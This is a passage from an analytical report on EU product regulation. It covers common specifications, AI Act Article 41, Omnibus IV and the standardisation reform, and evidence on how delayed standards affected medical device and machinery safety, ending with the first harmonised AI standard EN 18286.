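Common specifications can turn a vague requirement into a precise one. The diagnostics regulation requires in general terms that tests be sensitive and specific enough. Under the common specifications for HIV antibody screening tests, the manufacturer must try the test on at least 5,000 blood donors, and the test must give a negative result for at least 99.5 percent of those without the virus.

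### The three uses so far

Both medical regulations entered into force in May 2017, so the table counts from then.

| Common specifications | Adopted | Applied from | Time from law to adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing of single-use devices (2020/1207) | 19 August 2020 | 26 May 2021 | 3 years 3 months |
| High-risk diagnostics (2022/1107) | 4 July 2022 | 25 July 2024 | 5 years 1 month |
| Products without a medical purpose (2022/2346) | 1 December 2022 | 22 June 2023 | 5 years 6 months |

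Some hospitals clean and sterilise single-use devices, such as certain heart catheters, to reuse them. The Medical Devices Regulation lets member states exempt these hospitals from some of a manufacturer's duties if they follow common specifications on matters such as cleaning, testing and traceability. The legislators required the Commission to write these specifications by May 2020, then moved the deadline to May 2021. If the Commission had missed it, the hospitals would have followed harmonised standards and national rules instead, whereas common specifications are usually the fallback for missing standards.

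The specifications for products without a medical purpose cover coloured contact lenses, dermal fillers, liposuction equipment, hair-removal lasers and similar products. These carry much the same risks as medical devices, so the legislators brought them under the regulation, but only from the day the common specifications applied. The Commission had the same deadline of May 2021 and missed it by 18 months. The delay left these products outside the regulation altogether, whereas manufacturers are still bound by the law's requirements when a harmonised standard is late. Two days before the regulation began to apply to these products, the Commission lengthened the transition for some of them.

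The diagnostics specifications cover tests for blood groups and for infections such as HIV, hepatitis and syphilis. The Commission's stated reasons for adopting them included the lack of harmonised standards for some requirements and the danger to public health. Of the three sets of specifications, this one comes closest to replacing a missing standard. But the EU had regulated many of these tests through similar specifications since 2002, so the Commission was mostly updating an existing arrangement. Manufacturers could keep using the old version until July 2024.

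It is doubtful that common specifications were faster than standards. The three sets took about 4.6 years on average, against 6.1 years for a harmonised standard. But the two figures are measured from different starting points, and officials may have begun drafting well after May 2017. The medical standards are a closer comparison. The Commission had cited none of them when the reprocessing specifications came out, but it had cited ISO 13485 and ISO 14971 before the other two sets. CEN and CENELEC could adapt existing international texts, but they had to deliver more than 200 standards, while the Commission had to write three sets of specifications.

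In June 2020, CEN and CENELEC refused the Commission's request for medical device standards, which gave the Commission a good opportunity to use common specifications. Article 9 would have allowed this, because no harmonised standards existed under the new regulation. The Commission negotiated a new request instead. This was probably sensible, because manufacturers were already using ISO standards and the Commission could hardly have written 200 replacements. As a result, nobody has yet tried to use common specifications to rescue a law whose standards are late.

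### Article 41 of the AI Act

The AI Act's clause on common specifications sets narrower conditions than the medical rules. As the legislators adopted it in 2024, Article 41 allows the Commission to act only if both of these are true:

- The Commission has requested a harmonised standard, and the standards bodies have refused the request, missed the deadline, or produced a standard that does not comply with the request or does too little for fundamental rights.
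- The Official Journal lists no harmonised standard covering the requirement, and the Commission does not expect to cite one within a reasonable period.

The Commission must also tell a committee of member state representatives that it considers the conditions met. It then consults the Act's advisory forum, where CEN, CENELEC and ETSI have permanent seats, and puts the draft specifications to a vote of the member states. If it later cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the specifications that the standard replaces.

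An AI provider that follows the specifications gets a presumption of conformity, while one that doesn't must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent, as under the Medical Devices Regulation. Common specifications for AI would therefore be more binding than the standards they replaced. They could also define what the Act leaves undefined, such as how to measure an "appropriate level of accuracy". Article 41 also covers general-purpose AI models, although their providers currently rely on the code of practice.

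The Commission does not appear to have used Article 41 as of early December 2026. The first condition may have been met once, because the standards bodies missed the deadline of 30 April 2025 set in the original AI standardisation request. But the Commission can set a new deadline, as it did for medical devices when it moved most dates from 2024 to 2028, and the standards then no longer count as late under the clause.

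The second condition is harder to meet. While committees are producing drafts, the Commission can't easily claim that it expects no standard within a reasonable period, and the Act does not say how long that is. The Machinery Regulation sets nearly the same conditions, without the one on fundamental rights. In principle, the Commission could therefore have adopted common specifications for the new cybersecurity requirement for press brakes and similar machines. But prEN 50742 was already at its final vote, so the Commission would have had trouble arguing that no standard was on the way.

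The EU has postponed the AI rules instead. *Council final green light on AI Omnibus*, a notice from the trade association European Outdoor Group, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products. If the Commission started on common specifications now and took as long as it did for its fastest set, the one on reprocessing, they would arrive in early 2030. The Commission could finish sooner by adapting the committees' drafts, but it would probably need permission from CEN and CENELEC, which claim copyright in them.

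### Omnibus IV

Sixteen older product laws, including those on lifts, pressure equipment, protective equipment, gas appliances and radio equipment, have no clause on common specifications. On 21 May 2025, the European Commission (2025) proposed adding one to each as part of Omnibus IV, a package meant to reduce paperwork for businesses. The AI Act is not among the sixteen because its Article 41 already provides for common specifications.

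The change could matter a good deal for connected devices. A firm whose payment device falls under one of the restrictions on EN 18031 currently needs a notified body to assess it. Common specifications could let the firm assess the device itself, if the final law treats them like cited standards for that purpose.

The Commission had several reasons for wanting common specifications. KAN notes that in January 2025 the Commission linked them to competitiveness for the first time; before that, it had introduced them one law at a time. Kommerskollegium also cites the 2024 ruling on free access to standards and the dispute with ISO and IEC. The Commission also argued that a general reform of standardisation would come too late for firms already facing gaps in standards, and that common specifications would help in the meantime.

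Kommerskollegium found the original wording vague because it did not clearly require the Commission to seek a harmonised standard first, so common specifications could have become an ordinary alternative to standards. CEN and CENELEC wanted the Machinery Regulation's conditions copied into the other laws. On the same day as the proposal, CEN and CENELEC (2025) published a response to the Commission's single market strategy, in which they said that the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and the batteries law already contained similar clauses.

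Parliament's internal market committee partly answered these concerns. The European Parliament's *Amending certain Regulations as regards digitalisation and common specifications (Omnibus IV)* (2026) summarises the committee's position. The Commission could adopt common specifications where no standard existed, where all the standards bodies had refused a request, or where the standards were late or did not meet the request. It could also do so "as a last resort" to address an urgent concern about non-compliant products. Parliament could object to a specification that fell short of the essential requirements, and the Commission would have to consider the objection. The Commission's power to adopt common specifications would end when the revised Standardisation Regulation entered into force.

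The Council had adopted its own position in September 2025, according to *Omnibus IV*, a note from CECE, the construction equipment makers' association. The two sides reached a provisional agreement in June 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU deal to expand small business support to mid-sized firms* reports that the agreement allows common specifications as a fallback when harmonised standards are "unavailable or insufficient". The word "insufficient" leaves the Commission some discretion to decide when a standard falls short.

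Parliament approved the deal on 24 November 2026, by 627 votes to 4 for the directive on digitalisation and common specifications and 622 to 2 for the regulation, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Imprese*. On 26 November the deal still needed the Council's formal approval, according to První zprávy's *Evropská unie chce omezit byrokracii. Úlevy mají získat i větší podniky* (2026). The Council does not seem to have given it by early December, though it rarely refuses at this stage.

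Even with quick approval, the new power may come too late to be useful as a stopgap. The regulation will apply 30 months after it enters into force, and member states have 24 months to transpose the directive. If the Council approves both in December 2026, the directive will take effect around the beginning of 2029 and the regulation around the middle of that year, unless the final texts let the Commission use the power earlier. If those texts kept the expiry clause that Parliament's committee wanted, and the wider reform enters into force before those dates, the power could end before the Commission has used it.

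### The October 2026 reform proposal

The Commission proposed that wider reform on 6 October 2026, as a new regulation to replace the 2012 one. *Norme tecniche per le imprese, la proposta di regolamento* (Bonini, 2026) puts the expected savings at €300 million a year. The proposal keeps harmonised standards as the normal route and makes common specifications a "targeted fallback measure", as EUbusiness summarises it.

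A newer idea is to let firms rely on interim documents while the full standard is being prepared. Had this been possible in 2026, the Commission might have accepted an interim document on machinery cybersecurity, and makers of listed machines might not have needed a notified body in January 2027. If the final standard differs from the interim document, though, firms may have to redo part of their work. The Commission also wants to use more technical specifications from outside the official system. Davide Galli, president of the small-business federation SMEunited, said in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) that citing technical specifications could give small firms a presumption of conformity sooner.

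The biggest change may be that the Commission could send requests to organisations other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, so a refusal like the one over medical devices would no longer leave it with no one else to ask. ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ's *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), from a Greek organisation that promotes open technologies, considers this especially valuable for software, where many of the most important standards come from bodies without official EU recognition. One is the World Wide Web Consortium, which writes the standards for web pages. OpenForum Europe, which campaigns for open-source software, also welcomed the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026). Both groups want such bodies to have more influence, so their support is unsurprising.

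CEN and CENELEC support the aim of faster standardisation but say that parts of the proposal could weaken the system, in a statement carried by Zazoom's *CEN e CENELEC intervengono sulla proposta della Commissione UE per la revisione* (2026). They want European standardisation to be "more solid, not fragmented". They have an obvious interest in keeping their exclusive role, but three small-business groups whose members would gain from faster standards, SBS, SMEunited and EBC, also warned of fragmentation if the Commission used common specifications or the new organisations as anything more than a strict last resort. The groups also worry that free access to standards will cost the standards bodies income that might otherwise help small firms send experts to committees. Their *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), dated 3 December, asks for stronger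 representation of small firms.

The Commission's estimate that the average time would fall from six years to four is optimistic. In 2024, the Commission took about 2.6 years to prepare the request and check the finished standard, and the committees took 3.1 years to draft it. Saving two years would require the Commission to do its part in about seven months, the committees to draft about three times as fast, or both to make large savings. Clearer deadlines alone are unlikely to achieve this, because standardisation requests already contain deadlines and committees regularly miss them. Interim documents might help firms more, even if the full standard still took six years.

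The proposal also has a practical problem, because its procedure for common specifications differs from the one in Omnibus IV. ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ points out this difference and asks the Commission to choose a single approach. Parliament and the Council have only begun to examine the proposal, so they have time to fix this.

### Are common specifications a good idea?

The best argument for common specifications is that they would give firms something definite to build to when no standard exists. Under laws like the Machinery Regulation, they would also let a firm with a sound product avoid a notified body, which would leave notified bodies more time for products that need an outside check. The standards bodies now face no competition for the Commission's requests, and they might work faster if they believed the Commission would otherwise write the rules itself. However, the three medical uses of common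 specifications, none of them aimed at a late standard, have not made that threat very believable.

Industry associations fear that the threat of common specifications could backfire. Their *Joint statement on the Commission's proposal on Common Specifications* warns of a "parallel structure" that would undermine the partnership between public authorities and industry. Firms pay their engineers to sit on committees partly because the resulting standards matter. If the Commission can bypass a committee, firms may send fewer people and the standards may come even later. A rule like Article 41's, under which a cited standard replaces the specifications, reduces this danger because firms still have a reason to take part.

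A related objection, from CEN and CENELEC, is that specifications written outside their system may fail to achieve their purpose or be impractical, because fewer independent technical experts have worked on them. The objection is serious for products like press brakes, where the knowledge sits mainly with manufacturers and safety engineers. It is weaker where public bodies have their own experts. Public laboratories and blood services know a great deal about HIV tests, for example, and the diagnostics specifications could build on twenty years of use. For AI, its strength depends on whether the Commission can hire or borrow enough people who know how to test these systems.

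Critics also say that common specifications are written less openly than standards. Kommerskollegium found it unclear whether the Commission would consult as widely as standards committees do. But the committees are less open in practice than their rules suggest, because taking part is expensive. Member states can also block common specifications, and they answer to their voters in a way that a standards committee does not. The simplest remedy would be to require a public consultation on every draft, which would take the Commission a few months.

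Trade law and copyright conflict when the Commission writes common specifications. World Trade Organization rules require governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. This favours using ISO and IEC texts, but ISO and IEC own them, and the Commission has to publish its specifications for free. According to Kommerskollegium, the Commission can either leave the international standards out and diverge from global practice, or reproduce them without payment and risk another lawsuit.

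This dilemma is probably manageable. Copyright protects the wording of a standard, not the method it describes. The specifications for products without a medical purpose, for example, set out in the Commission's own words a risk management process whose steps closely resemble those of ISO 14971. Where the exact text matters, as with a detailed test method, the EU could pay for a licence. The trade rule on technical regulations applies only to documents that firms must follow. It is therefore less likely to cover common specifications that only give a presumption of conformity than those under the Medical Devices Regulation or the AI Act, where a firm must follow them or justify an equivalent.

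## What happened to safety

The delays could have hurt people in three ways. Unsafe products could have stayed on sale under the old rules. Safe products could have disappeared from the market because certification took too long or cost too much. And manufacturers could have put off safer designs, like the company that had a reason not to add a clamp to its older infusion pump.

Nobody has worked out how many people the delays injured or protected. There is good evidence that the old medical device rules let unsafe products through, but no count of the harm from keeping those rules longer. Surveys suggest that patients with rare conditions are losing devices, though the cost of the new rules probably explains more of this than the delays. The claim that delay held back safer designs is based mostly on reasoning. Machinery accidents fell sharply around the time of the last reform, but the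 statistics can't show why.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that sold silicone breast implants around the world. Around 2000, its managers began filling some of them with industrial silicone, which was much cheaper than the medical silicone that French and European safety standards required. According to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, the company hid this by keeping its purchases of industrial silicone out of its books and falsifying invoices to make it look as if it had bought the expected amount of medical silicone.

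French authorities received information about possible problems in 2009 and uncovered the fraud in 2010. They took the implants off the market, PIP went bankrupt, and its managers went to prison. By then hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants. Many couldn't be sure they had them, because their countries kept no adequate registers. Women who did know could find out which silicone was in their implants only by having them removed, because PIP had used the two kinds at random. Early studies found that PIP implants ruptured and leaked more often than others, and several health agencies advised women to have them taken out.

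PIP needed a notified body's approval to sell the implants, and it hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. TÜV had to check PIP's quality system, examine the design file and monitor the company afterwards. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV made eight visits to the factory, all announced in advance. It never examined an implant or audited PIP's business records.

Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had checked the delivery notes and invoices. The first German court found that she had not proved that she was injured or that her implants contained industrial silicone, and that TÜV had not breached its obligations. The appeal court held that TÜV owed patients no duty, because its checks served to get the manufacturer's products onto the market. Courts in different countries disagreed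 about how much certifiers had to do, as van Leeuwen describes in *PIP Breast Implants, the EU's New Approach for Goods and Market Surveillance* (2017).

Germany's highest civil court then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the old directive required. In *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check business records, but had to act if they had evidence that a device might not comply. It also held that their work is meant to protect patients, which undercut the German appeal court's reasoning. The Court left the conditions for claiming damages to national law, provided that the law treats patients' claims no worse than similar domestic ones and doesn't make them practically impossible.

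The directive therefore required a certifier to respond to evidence of a problem but not to look for it. A company that hid its fraud well could pass every visit. The Commission's December 2025 proposal would move back towards this position, because notified bodies would make unannounced visits only if they had a specific reason. TÜV seems to have had no such reason to visit PIP in ten years.

PIP broke standards that already existed, so a late standard did not cause the scandal. The case matters here because legacy devices still rely on certificates issued under the directive that allowed such weak checks, but a recent legacy certificate is probably more reliable than PIP's was. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) notes that the EU tightened the rules on designating and monitoring notified bodies in 2013.

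Other scandals of the period, over certain metal-on-metal hip joints and surgical meshes that harmed patients, involved no fraud. The European Commission attributes the safety problems of those years partly to a lack of clinical data. These cases are closer to the risk that legacy devices pose, because a manufacturer can follow the old rules honestly and still know too little about how its device behaves in the body.

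### Devices that Europe approved first

Under the old directives, new devices often reached patients in Europe years before patients in the United States. *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* (Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister, 2014) examined 27 heart and blood vessel devices that had recently received the CE marking. European approval came three to seven years before American approval, and only seven of the devices had been approved in the United States. The researchers could not see the clinical data that the notified bodies had used, so they relied on assessments that Austria carried out before deciding whether to pay for the treatments.

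Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, tested whether devices that came to Europe first were less safe. They followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices approved in the EU between 2005 and 2010, and searched European and American databases up to January 2016 for safety alerts and recalls.

| | Approved first in the EU | Approved first in the US |
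|---|---|---|
| Devices | 232 | 77 |
| Devices with an alert or recall | 62 | 11 |
| Share | 27% | 14% |

After adjusting for time, device type, regulatory route and company size, the researchers found a hazard ratio of 2.9. This means that at any given time, a device approved first in the EU was about 2.9 times as likely to have an alert or recall as one approved first in the US. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.4 to 6.2, partly because only 11 of the devices approved first in the US had a problem. The difference could be modest or very large, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

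An alert or recall doesn't always mean that someone was hurt. Timing may also explain part of the result. When a device reached the US first, doctors there had a chance to find its faults before it came to Europe. European patients were more often the first to use a device if the EU approved it first. But this explanation also counts partly against the old rules, because they let manufacturers start selling in Europe with less evidence.

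Doctors often couldn't check that evidence for themselves. Hwang and colleagues classed 75 of the devices as major innovations and found published results of the main clinical trial for only 37. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* quotes a notified body that treated the clinical data as commercially sensitive because it was working for the manufacturer.

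This is the best evidence that keeping the old rules longer carried a risk, but we can't tell from it how large the risk was. The study covers devices when they were new. A legacy device still on sale in 2026 has been in use for at least five years, and manufacturers will have withdrawn some of the worst ones. The danger per device is therefore probably lower than one would estimate from the hazard ratio.

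### Incident reports since the reform

Manufacturers must tell national authorities about serious incidents involving their devices. Recalling or modifying a device already in use, or warning its users about a danger, is called a field safety corrective action. Manufacturers inform users through a field safety notice. For its evaluation, the Commission asked national authorities how the numbers of incident reports, corrective actions and notices had changed.

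| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Serious incident reports | Up more than 20% |
| Manufacturers' periodic safety reports | Up more than 30% |
| Field safety corrective actions | Up about 1% |
| Product samples that authorities checked | Up more than eightfold |

Reported serious incidents rose 20 percent during the transition, but corrective actions hardly increased, which suggests that manufacturers mainly reported more of what was already happening. The new regulation had strengthened the reporting rules, so one would expect more reports even if devices were as safe as before.

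The figures are also incomplete, because only 18 of the 30 countries answered. The evaluation's main text gives the period for the first three rows as 2022 to 2024, but an annex gives it as 2017 to 2024. The European device market has grown by about 6 percent a year in value, or around 50 percent over seven years. Incident reports therefore grew more slowly than sales if the annex is right, but faster if the main text is right. Neither comparison is exact, because the value of sales also rises with prices.

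However, only 26 of the 170 manufacturers who answered the Commission's public consultation said they were submitting more incident reports than under the directives. A few large firms may account for most of the increase in reports, or manufacturers and authorities may count reports differently. Many incidents probably never reach the authorities. Only 15 of the 32 healthcare providers who answered said they knew how to report a problem with a device.

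Counts of safety notices can be misleading, as British data from before the reform show. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review from 2012, describes a study of UK recalls by Heneghan and colleagues. Field safety notices rose from 62 in 2006 to 757 in 2010, while the regulator's own alerts about critical safety problems stayed between 73 and 100 a year. It is more likely that manufacturers issued more notices or the regulator published more of them than that devices became twelve times as dangerous, which would probably have led to more alerts too. The researchers also asked manufacturers for details of 192 recalled devices, but only four manufacturers provided them.

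The European Commission says that no major safety crisis has occurred since it introduced the new rules. This is encouraging, but the regulation has applied for only five and a half years, and PIP's fraud went undetected for about ten. Legacy devices also still made up most of the market when the Commission wrote its evaluation, so the absence of a crisis can't be credited mainly to the new certificates. That absence also weakens the claim that the transition exposed patients to many dangerous old devices, since the available data show no surge in harm.

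The eightfold rise in product samples is the clearest sign of progress, since it measures something authorities did, but it comes from the same incomplete survey. The number of factory and other on-site inspections did not change, and fewer than a quarter of the inspection reports had a matching final report.

### Devices that disappeared

A hospital may lose access to a safe device because the manufacturer decides that a new certificate isn't worth the cost. This is most likely for products with few buyers, such as those for children or people with rare diseases.

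Suppose a small company's only product is a heart catheter for newborn babies, and it sells 200 a year. Manufacturers told the Commission that they paid about €640,000 on average for a first quality system certificate. A certificate lasts five years, so at that price the company would pay €640 per catheter, plus the cost of any new clinical data. A company selling 20,000 a year would pay €6.40 each. The average comes from only 25 replies, and small firms seem to pay much less than large ones, so the newborn catheter might cost far less to certify. But the company would still have to spread the cost over only 1,000 sales.

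Industry surveys suggest that many firms planned to stop selling some products. In a 2022 survey by MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, more than half of the manufacturers planned to cut their product range. In the association's 2024 survey of orphan device makers, about 52 percent said they would move all of these devices to the new rules, and 29 percent said they would move none. Among makers of diagnostic tests, about 27 percent expected to move less than 5 percent of their orphan products.

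These are only plans to withdraw products, and they come from an industry that was asking for lighter rules. A firm can also drop an old product because it has a better one. Manufacturers who answered the Commission's survey said they stopped products because of low sales, low profits or because the products had reached the end of their commercial life.

Hospitals have less reason to exaggerate, and they also report problems. Almost 60 percent of the healthcare professionals and their associations who answered the Commission's consultation reported trouble getting devices in the previous three years. In another survey, 61 percent of European hospital pharmacists said that device shortages were a problem in their hospital. Neither figure separates certification from other causes, such as supply problems after the pandemic. Of the 16 members of the public who answered the consultation, 15 reported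 no trouble, but this is little evidence about rare diseases because so small a group is unlikely to include anyone who needs an unusual implant.

The most direct evidence is the supply warnings that manufacturers have had to give since January 2025. The European Commission had counted about 40 when it wrote its evaluation. Roughly a third concerned devices with no alternative, so patients risked losing at least a dozen or so products that could not be replaced. This is far fewer than the surveys suggest, but the duty to warn began too late to capture earlier withdrawals, and some firms may not know that their product is irreplaceable.

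National authorities can also let a hospital use a device without the normal conformity assessment if patients need it, so an expired certificate doesn't always deprive patients of a device. They have done so about 750 times for medical devices and 49 times for diagnostic tests. The number of devices involved is smaller, because several countries often grant an exemption for the same one. Many of the exemptions also date from the pandemic. The EU has used its own version of the procedure only once.

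Hospital laboratories have a similar problem with tests they develop themselves. A study cited by the Commission found that about half of the diagnostic tests at a large Belgian university hospital were developed in-house, and that 70 percent of those had no commercial alternative. The new regulation adds conditions for such tests, including more documentation. Participants at a Commission workshop estimated that laboratories would give up 75 percent of these tests, but this is a forecast by people who dislike the rules.

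The evidence supports the claim that some patients risk losing devices that have no replacement. It does not show how many have been harmed or that delay was the main cause. The newborn catheter would be expensive to certify even if every standard had arrived on time. Late standards and overloaded notified bodies probably made the problem worse by adding work and uncertainty. The European Commission lists both limited notified body capacity and high costs as reasons for withdrawals.

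Postponing the deadlines almost certainly helped keep devices available in the short term. Without the 2023 extension, manufacturers would have lost the right to sell many legacy devices in May 2024, when notified bodies were still far behind. This is the best-supported benefit of the delays, though nobody can say how many patients it helped. National authorities might have let hospitals keep some of the devices anyway. The extension also did not make certification affordable for firms with very few customers, so some products may disappear in 2027 or 2028 instead.

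### Safer designs that never reached patients

A legacy device loses its status if its design changes significantly, so companies may have held back small safety improvements during the years of postponement.

There seem to be no figures on how often companies dropped planned changes to their devices. Notified bodies record the changes that manufacturers ask them to approve, but a change that a company drops leaves no public record. A researcher could compare how often companies modify legacy devices and newly certified ones, but companies may have chosen to certify the products they already planned to improve.

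The wider figures on innovation are also inconclusive. In a study for the Commission, 60 percent of those surveyed thought the regulation did nothing to encourage highly innovative devices. Yet the number of patents granted in medical technology rose by almost 30 percent between 2017 and 2024, and applications to run clinical investigations held steady. Companies may be inventing as much as before but selling new devices in the United States first, as many say they now do. European patients would then get those devices later. Given the findings of Hwang and colleagues, the delay may not always make those patients less safe, because early faults would emerge in American patients first.

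### Machinery accidents

The last major reform of machinery law took effect at the end of 2009, but the Commission let manufacturers keep using EN 954-1, the older and weaker standard for safety circuits, for two more years. If that extension caused many injuries, accident statistics might show it.

According to the European Commission's *Evaluation of the Machinery Directive* (2018), accidents among plant and machine operators and assemblers fell by 46 percent between 2008 and 2013. But in 2013, manufacturing, construction, agriculture, forestry and fishing together still had 1,863 fatal accidents and nearly 1.2 million others that kept someone off work for more than three days.

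The Commission concluded that it could not establish a clear link between the Directive and the fall. The statistics record the type of injury, the industry and the worker's occupation, but not which machine was involved or whether a machine fault or a human mistake caused the accident. They don't distinguish a worker who lost a finger because a guard switch failed from one who lost a finger after taking the guard off.

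The fall in accidents has other possible explanations. The period includes a deep recession, and factories that run fewer shifts have fewer accidents. Industrial machines also last a long time, so many of those in use in 2013 must have been built before the Directive applied. New machines would have had to be very much safer to cut accidents by almost half in so short a time. The fall also does not prove that extending EN 954-1 was harmless, because a few dozen injuries from badly designed safety circuits would not be noticeable in a total of more than a million accidents.

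About 70 percent of respondents to the evaluation thought machinery accidents had become less common over the previous ten years. But 36 percent thought there were more unsafe or non-compliant machines around, while 45 percent thought there were fewer.

#### Were certified machines safer?

When a standard was late, makers of listed machines had to go to notified bodies. This would at least have brought some benefit if certified machines were clearly safer than self-assessed ones. Many in the industry believe they are safer. In the Commission's survey, 49 percent of respondents rated examination by a notified body as very effective at protecting users, compared with 41 percent for self-assessment based on harmonised standards.

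Inspectors from 13 member states checked chainsaws and vehicle servicing lifts and found that the certified products had significantly more technical faults than the self-assessed ones. Every product without a technical fault was self-assessed.

Only makers that had fully followed cited standards could self-assess these products, so the certified group probably included more machines that departed from a standard. The inspectors' result may therefore reflect the value of the standards more than the quality of the certifiers, and it does not show that certification makes machines worse. The inspectors may also have used those standards to decide what counted as a fault, which would favour machines built to them.

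The result covers only two kinds of product, so it doesn't justify a general rule. But it is one of the few direct tests of whether a notified body's involvement makes products safer, and it provides no evidence that sending more machines to certifiers makes up for a missing standard.

### Why the data can't settle the question

To measure how the delays affected safety, researchers would need to know what would have happened without them. Medical devices offer no obvious comparison group, because the same regulation applied across the EU from the same day. Comparing Europe with the United States is difficult because the two systems differed in many other ways before the reform. Comparing Europe before and after 2021 is also difficult, because the European Commission found that there were no consolidated EU statistics on device safety under the old directives. The Commission says that estimating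 what would have happened without the reform is "not feasible".

The pandemic makes it even harder to compare safety over time. It postponed operations, disrupted supplies and kept auditors out of factories just as the new rules were about to apply. A fall in incidents in 2020 could mean that devices were safer, or only that surgeons implanted fewer of them.

Better records would have helped, but the EU's planned database, EUDAMED, was delayed. It was meant to list devices, manufacturers, certificates and serious incidents. In 2017 the Commission expected all of it to be working and mandatory between 2022 and 2024. The Commission later made four of the six parts mandatory from 28 May 2026. The part for incident reports was to follow later, and the part for clinical investigations was still under development when the Commission wrote its evaluation.

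Without a complete list of devices, nobody can calculate how often a given type goes wrong. A hip implant with fifty serious incidents may be safer than one with ten if surgeons have used it ten times as often. Nobody knows exactly how many legacy devices have moved to the new rules, either. The Austrian National Public Health Institute asked notified bodies for estimates in October 2024, and 15 of 50 said that more than three-quarters of their clients with old certificates had finished the move. In December 2025, only 7 of 52 said so. Clients who have finished don't go back, so either the notified bodies had taken on many new clients or the estimates were rough.

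EUDAMED should eventually let researchers compare legacy devices with similar ones certified under the new regulation, which would be the most useful test of whether leaving the old devices on sale was dangerous. But during the transition, legacy devices are exempt from the requirement for a unique identification code, which makes a device traceable. Manufacturers also chose which products to certify first, and may have begun with those that had the best clinical evidence. If the newly certified devices turn out to be safer, researchers will still have to work out whether the new rules improved them or they were safer from the start.

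## High-risk AI systems under the AI Act

By early December 2026 the Commission had cited only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI systems. It covers how a company organises its quality management and gives little guidance on how accurate, robust or secure an AI system must be. Most duties for these systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect six days earlier, postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

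The AI Act classes a system as high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III lists the uses, which include ranking job applications, scoring exams, deciding who gets credit and recognising faces. Annex I lists the laws that regulate the products. For example, an AI system that controls the dose in an infusion pump is high-risk because a fault could injure the patient and a notified body must assess the pump.

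### The standards programme

The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its standardisation request for the AI Act on 22 May 2023, according to *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter from the European Ombudsman to the Commission's president. The Act entered into force more than a year later, in August 2024. The machinery committees did not receive their request until 18 months after their law entered into force.

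CEN and CENELEC still missed their first deadline, April 2025. In June 2025 the Commission revised the request and gave them until August, but they missed that deadline too (European Parliament briefing *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026). The early request probably gained them less time than it seems, because for the first year they were drafting standards for a law still under negotiation. The revised request tied the standards to Articles 9 to 15 of the final Act.

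The request covers ten areas, which Longterm Wiki lists in a summary of CEN and CENELEC's plans. The table combines three of them because they fall under the same article.

| Area | Article | What a standard has to settle | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | How the company organises its work | Cited |
| Risk management | 9 | How to find and reduce dangers to health, safety and rights | In development |
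| Data | 10 | When training and test data are good enough | In development |
| Logging | 12 | Which events the system must record | In development |
| Transparency | 13 | What users need to know about the system | In development |
| Human oversight | 14 | How a person can notice and correct errors | In development |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 15 | How to measure each, and how much is enough | In development |
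| Conformity assessment | 43 | How to check a system against the Act | In development |

The risk management standard, prEN 18228, was still a working draft in October 2025, six months after the original deadline for the whole set.

#### The first citation

The quality management standard, EN 18286, was the first to reach public comment. The comment period ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Lumenova AI (2025), which sells AI governance software. iTeh's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry with part of the draft, shows that the formal vote closed on 11 June. CEN and CENELEC approved the standard on 12 July and announced its publication at the end of that month in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).

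According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, the Commission cited the standard on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision 2026/2274. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) confirms this and says that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October. October is the month of citation, although Parliament's briefing gives it as the month of publication.

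EN 18286 took about 3.4 years from request to citation, roughly a year less than the average harmonised standard. The Commission checked and cited it in three months, compared with an average of more than eight. It would still have been ten weeks late if the duties had begun in August 2026 as planned.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications. The draft of EN 18286 required such a company to identify the legal requirements that apply, assign responsibility for them, plan its tests, manage its data, control changes and report serious incidents. If the company follows the final standard, authorities must presume that its quality management complies with Article 17(1).

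According to Lumenova AI, the presumption also covers the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires a provider to draw up technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date. It does not cover what the documentation has to prove. The company still has no cited standard that specifies how often the software may rank a qualified applicant too low, or how to measure that.

EN 18286 took just under a year from the opening of public comment to citation. At that speed, any standard that opens for comment after about 18 December 2026 will miss the first new application date, 2 December 2027. For AI in products, where the application date is in August 2028, comment would have to open by mid-August 2027.

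### Why AI standards are hard to write

Medical device makers could rely on mature international standards while they waited for citations. AI providers had a seemingly similar standard, ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which covers how an organisation manages AI. But according to adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that this standard did not fully match the AI Act. An organisation using ISO/IEC 42001 largely sets its own objectives, while EN 18286 defines quality as compliance with the Act. The committee therefore wrote EN 18286 as a new standard, with an annex showing how the two correspond.

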